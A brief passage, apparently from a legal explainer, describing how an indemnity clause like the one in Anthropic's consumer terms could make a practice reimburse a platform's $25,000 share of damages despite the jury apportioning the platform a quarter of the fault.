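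Once the platform has paid its $25,000, an indemnity like the one in Anthropic's consumer terms could still require the practice to reimburse it, if a court enforced the indemnity. The practice would then pay for all of the harm, even though the jury had found the platform a quarter to blame.
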